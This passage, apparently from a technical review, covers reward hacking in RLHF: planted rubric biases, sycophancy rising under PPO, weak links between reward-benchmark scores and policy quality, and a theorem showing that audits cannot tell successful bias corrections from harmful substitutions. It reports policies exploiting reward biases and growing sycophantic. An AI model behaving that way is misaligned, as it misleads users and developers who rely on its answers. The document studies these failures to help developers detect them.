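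The OpenAI case resembles the engineered experiment because the creature words probably accompanied the quality OpenAI wanted, playfulness, and because the model's own outputs shaped its later training data. But OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether the words themselves raised the reward or the playful answers that contained them did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so the case also doesn't show whether a robust reward model would have helped.

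Sycophancy is a different kind of natural case because agreeing with a user's mistake makes an answer worse. Shapira and colleagues found that a policy tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than it had been before reinforcement learning. A reward model that judged accuracy correctly would work against this bias, but in favour of the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' policy. A robust design's success in reducing sycophancy would therefore be little evidence of how it handles biases that come with better answers.

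*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted several biases in a reward based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Policies learned to exploit the biases towards certain words and towards self-praise on both datasets tested. They did not exploit a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset, or towards a certain format on the other, so a bias in the reward does not always grow during training. When policies did exploit a bias, they did worse on tests of the task they had trained on than a policy trained without the planted bias. An ordinary quality check could reveal a problem in those cases, but not in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where quality and the bias rose together.

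### Recording why a response won

Hahm and colleagues argue that changing the reward model is not enough, and developers need to separate quality from the unwanted feature when they generate responses, label them or optimise the policy. The controls support this. The feature stopped becoming more common when answers with and without it were equally good, and no change to the reward model achieved this without lowering quality.

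At the labelling stage, a developer could record a rater's reasons for preferring a response along with the preference itself. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tried this with reward models for robot tasks. Ordinary models improved only slightly as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, which the paper attributes to the extra data reinforcing their reliance on spurious features. A model that also learned from the stated reasons kept improving with more data.

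Raters' reasons could help with the bias towards the word "AI", since a rater would cite the answer's safety, not the word, to explain the choice. But the policy would still have few good answers that omit the word. Under Best-of-N, even a reward model that had learned the reasons perfectly would choose a safe answer with the word over a harmful one without it.

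## Can a test of the reward model show in advance that a bias will not grow?

Developers usually test a reward model before they optimise a policy against it. They use it to score a fixed set of responses, then check how often it scores the better response higher, or how closely its scores follow length. This takes far less compute than a reinforcement-learning run, so a test that could rule out that a bias will grow would be useful.

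A test on fixed responses can't show in advance that a bias will not grow. It measures how the reward model scores those responses, but growth depends on the responses the policy produces during optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results can precede either a successful correction or a harmful one. A trial run of the optimisation gives better evidence, as long as the developer measures several biases in the output.

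### Two sets of responses

The fixed set of test responses, called the audit distribution, may come from a public benchmark, the preference data or the reference policy. The optimised policy's own responses, called the policy-induced distribution, don't exist until optimisation has run, and each reward model leads to a different distribution.

RewardBench is a typical audit set. Accuracy on its pairs measures how often a reward model errs, but not in which direction. Suppose the better response is longer in 70 of 100 pairs and shorter in the other 30. One reward model makes random errors and gets 80% of each group right. Another gets all 70 of the first group right, but only 10 of the other 30. Both are 80% accurate, but the first model prefers the longer response in 62 pairs and the second in 90.

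A developer could find this difference by reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair. This check doesn't help if the reward behaves differently on the policy's new responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an example from Park and colleagues (2024), who studied the implicit reward of DPO policies, meaning the reward for which a policy would be the exact optimum. This reward was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data, but substantially correlated with it on the trained policy's responses. Adding a length penalty to DPO made the responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

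An audit can also test the wrong thing. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the four public reward models scored responses containing the word "AI" lower than matched responses without it. They would have passed a test that checked whether they favoured the word, but it still became more common under Best-of-N.

### How well benchmarks predict policies

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, compares reward models' benchmark scores with the results of optimising against them. Four of the reward models came from Tulu, a family of open language models, and had trained on prompts like those used for PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, but the policies tuned against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on downstream tests. Under Best-of-N, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score did better than the one with the highest (53.6 against 52.4).

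Other reward models, which came from a different family than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and under Best-of-N but lagged in PPO. This is probably because a mismatch between the reward model and the policy matters more on the new responses that PPO produces.

Earlier work had found similar mismatches. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), 70-billion-parameter reward models were best at selecting from 16 responses, but a 13-billion-parameter model scored highest on RewardBench. Better reward models brought only small gains when used for PPO. Lamparth and colleagues note that the model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest of four PPO policies, while a model scoring 73.6 produced the strongest. However, the four policies were only 1.2 points apart, and each came from a single run.

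*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF performance among top reward models. The paper introduces a competing benchmark, and a correlation among only the top models can be low or negative even if RewardBench separates good models from bad ones.

In the most systematic comparison that Lamparth and colleagues found, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the optimised policy was 0.75 under Best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the reward model with the higher accuracy of any two would produce the better policy about 78% of the time under Best-of-N and 72% under PPO. Adding more responses per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about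 0.05.

Benchmark accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to discard poor reward models, but a weak way to choose between good ones. All of these studies compared overall quality rather than the growth of any particular bias.

### Sorting the outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues study corrections that target one named bias, such as length. They compare two optimised policies, one tuned with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, at the same β. Two quantities determine the outcome:

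ΔJ = average true reward with the correction − average true reward without it

Δⱼ = average of another spurious feature j with the correction − its average without it

| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature changes | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
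| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A win rate alone can't separate the two columns.

### One audit, four outcomes

By the impossibility theorem, no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audited response.

Lamparth and colleagues prove it with an example that has three features. Let f₁ be length, f₂ a confident tone and f₃ accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. (The proof works for any three features.) Then

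true reward = f₃

learned reward = f₁ + f₂ + f₃

corrected reward = f₂ + f₃

The three features are independent on the audit set. The correction succeeds by normal standards, since it lowers the correlation between reward and length from 0.58 to 0 and raises the reward model's ranking accuracy from 70% to 75%.

The optimised policy depends on how the features go together in the reference policy's responses. If these follow a normal distribution, the exponential formula from the first section moves the average of each feature to

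average of fⱼ = [w₁ cov(fⱼ, f₁) + w₂ cov(fⱼ, f₂) + w₃ cov(fⱼ, f₃)] / β

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the features in the reward. The covariance, cov, is positive for two features that tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The correction changes w₁ from 1 to 0, so

change in f₂ = −cov(f₁, f₂) / β

change in true reward = −cov(f₁, f₃) / β

The next table applies these formulas to four reference policies with β = 1. In all four, f₂ and f₃ are uncorrelated.

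| Reference policy | cov(f₁, f₂) | cov(f₁, f₃) | Change in f₂ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit set, so the audit score is the same in every row. Policies A and B tend to be less accurate when they write more, so rewarding length had lowered their accuracy. It had happened to raise the accuracy of policies C and D, which tend to be more accurate when they write more.

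By the same formula, average length after the correction is 0.5 below the reference policy's for A, unchanged for B, 0.75 above it for C and 0.5 above it for D. Length still grows for C and D, even though the corrected reward gives no credit for it, because the reward favours confident and accurate answers, and these policies' confident or accurate answers tend to be longer. The audit therefore can't show whether the targeted bias will stop growing.

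"Harm" here means only a smaller gain in accuracy. All four corrected policies end up equally accurate, one standard deviation above their reference policies. C and D count as failures because the uncorrected reward would have raised their accuracy further, by 1.25 and 1.5 standard deviations.

### What the theorem depends on

The proof needs an audit set that differs from the reference policy's own responses. If the audit set consists of those responses and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome without training. The developer weights each response by exp(reward/β), normalises the weights for each prompt, and computes the averages with the original and the corrected reward. This works only under mild optimisation, because under stronger optimisation a few responses receive nearly all the weight. For policy A, 10,000 reweighted responses are about as informative as 1,350 ordinary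 samples at β = 1, but only about three at β = 0.5.

Public benchmarks rarely consist of responses from a developer's own policy, so the assumption is realistic for them. But the theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. The correlation between length and accuracy varies widely across the four reference policies, from −0.5 to 0.5, and two real policies from the same family may be more alike.

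The word "substitution" can also be misleading, because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature, whether it rises or falls. For policies B and C, the confident tone falls from 1.5 to 1 standard deviations above the reference level. Most developers would welcome this fall, but because of it B is classed as a "contaminated" success and C as a case of "substitution".

The theorem doesn't depend on this choice. If cov(f₁, f₂) is −0.5 for B and C, the correction raises the confident tone from 0.5 to 1, and the audit scores stay the same. In this model, removing the reward for one bias increases a second bias only if the two are negatively correlated in the reference policy's responses. The reward for length had been suppressing the second bias. Sycophantic answers would fit this pattern, since they tended to be shorter in the data on personal conflicts.

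Another weakness is that the labels don't take the targeted bias into account. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the learned reward includes both length and its square, and the correction subtracts a linear trend fitted to the audit set. When the audited responses are much shorter than the reference policy's, the fitted trend is negative, so subtracting it increases the reward for length. By the paper's formulas, average length then rises by 0.7 standard deviations. True reward also rises, by 0.14, because longer answers are slightly better in this simulation. The result counts as a contaminated success even though the correction made the targeted bias worse. With audited responses of typical length, the same procedure lowers true reward by 0.10 and counts as harmful substitution, so the choice of audit set alone can change the outcome.

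A second theorem shows that a developer can always identify the outcome by measuring true reward and every other spurious feature on the responses of both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. These quantities are hard to obtain, because a judge has to stand in for true reward and may share the reward model's biases, and nobody has a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a test can at most rule out substitution among the features it measured.

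### Thirty papers on bias correction

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. They concluded that none reports enough to show a successful mitigation by their definition.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose in the optimised policy, but the other spurious features needed were not reported | 12 |
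| No measurement of how true reward changed in the optimised policy | 13 |

Lamparth and colleagues found the fall for two of the five works in the first row by re-testing calibration and the linear probe themselves. No surveyed work measured the optimised policy's confidence, the feature that rose in their GRPO experiment with a length penalty.

The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the corrections failed. Its standard is also strict, because a paper that tracked two or three other features without giving a full list would not meet it. Some of the corrections in the 12 works in the middle row may have succeeded.

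### Running a trial optimisation

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the output of optimised policies. Their advice is mostly about comparing a corrected reward with the original one. To find out whether a bias grows, a developer also needs measurements from before optimisation. A trial could go as follows:

1. List the features to track before training. Besides the targeted bias, the list should include at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and hedging.
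2. Choose two reference policies from different model families, and measure every feature and the quality of the responses before optimisation.
3. Optimise each policy against the original reward and the corrected reward, with several random seeds.
4. Measure the same features and quality again on new prompts, using a judge that does not share the reward model's training data or instructions.
5. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, since a change in scale acts like a change in β.

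An automated search can add features that a developer would not think to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, ran such a search on the Skywork reward model used in the GRPO experiment. The model rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a language-model judge rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy need not learn every bias in its reward model, which is another reason to measure the policy.

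For the optimisation step, Lamparth and colleagues suggest either Best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO. Best-of-N takes less compute, but *RewardBench 2* shows that a reward model can do well under Best-of-N and badly under PPO. Best-of-N is also unaffected by the scale of the rewards. It can reveal a bias early, but a developer who plans to use PPO needs at least one trial with PPO.

Such trials can take fairly little compute. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks its benchmark against both Best-of-16 and PPO using a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, so that gains reflect the reward model more than the policy's own ability. This suits ranking reward models by quality but is less suitable for predicting a bias, because the outcome can change with the reference policy, as the four-policy example shows. Lamparth and colleagues used only one reference policy and one reward model in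 their GRPO experiment.

The developer also needs about 700 responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a bias rate of 15% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Results vary between training runs too, so the developer needs several seeds. Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the margin of error as zero, so a small, noisy trial can make a correction look free of side effects. Tracking many features, on the other hand, makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

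If quality falls, the developer can repeat the trial with a weaker correction. The full correction was too strong if removing half of the length trend improves the policy but removing all of it makes the policy worse. If every partial correction lowers quality, as for policy D, the feature probably accompanies something valuable in the policy's responses, and adjusting the strength won't solve the problem.

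Shapira and colleagues proved that these reversals are possible, so the last trial before deployment should use the policy, β and number of steps planned for the real run.
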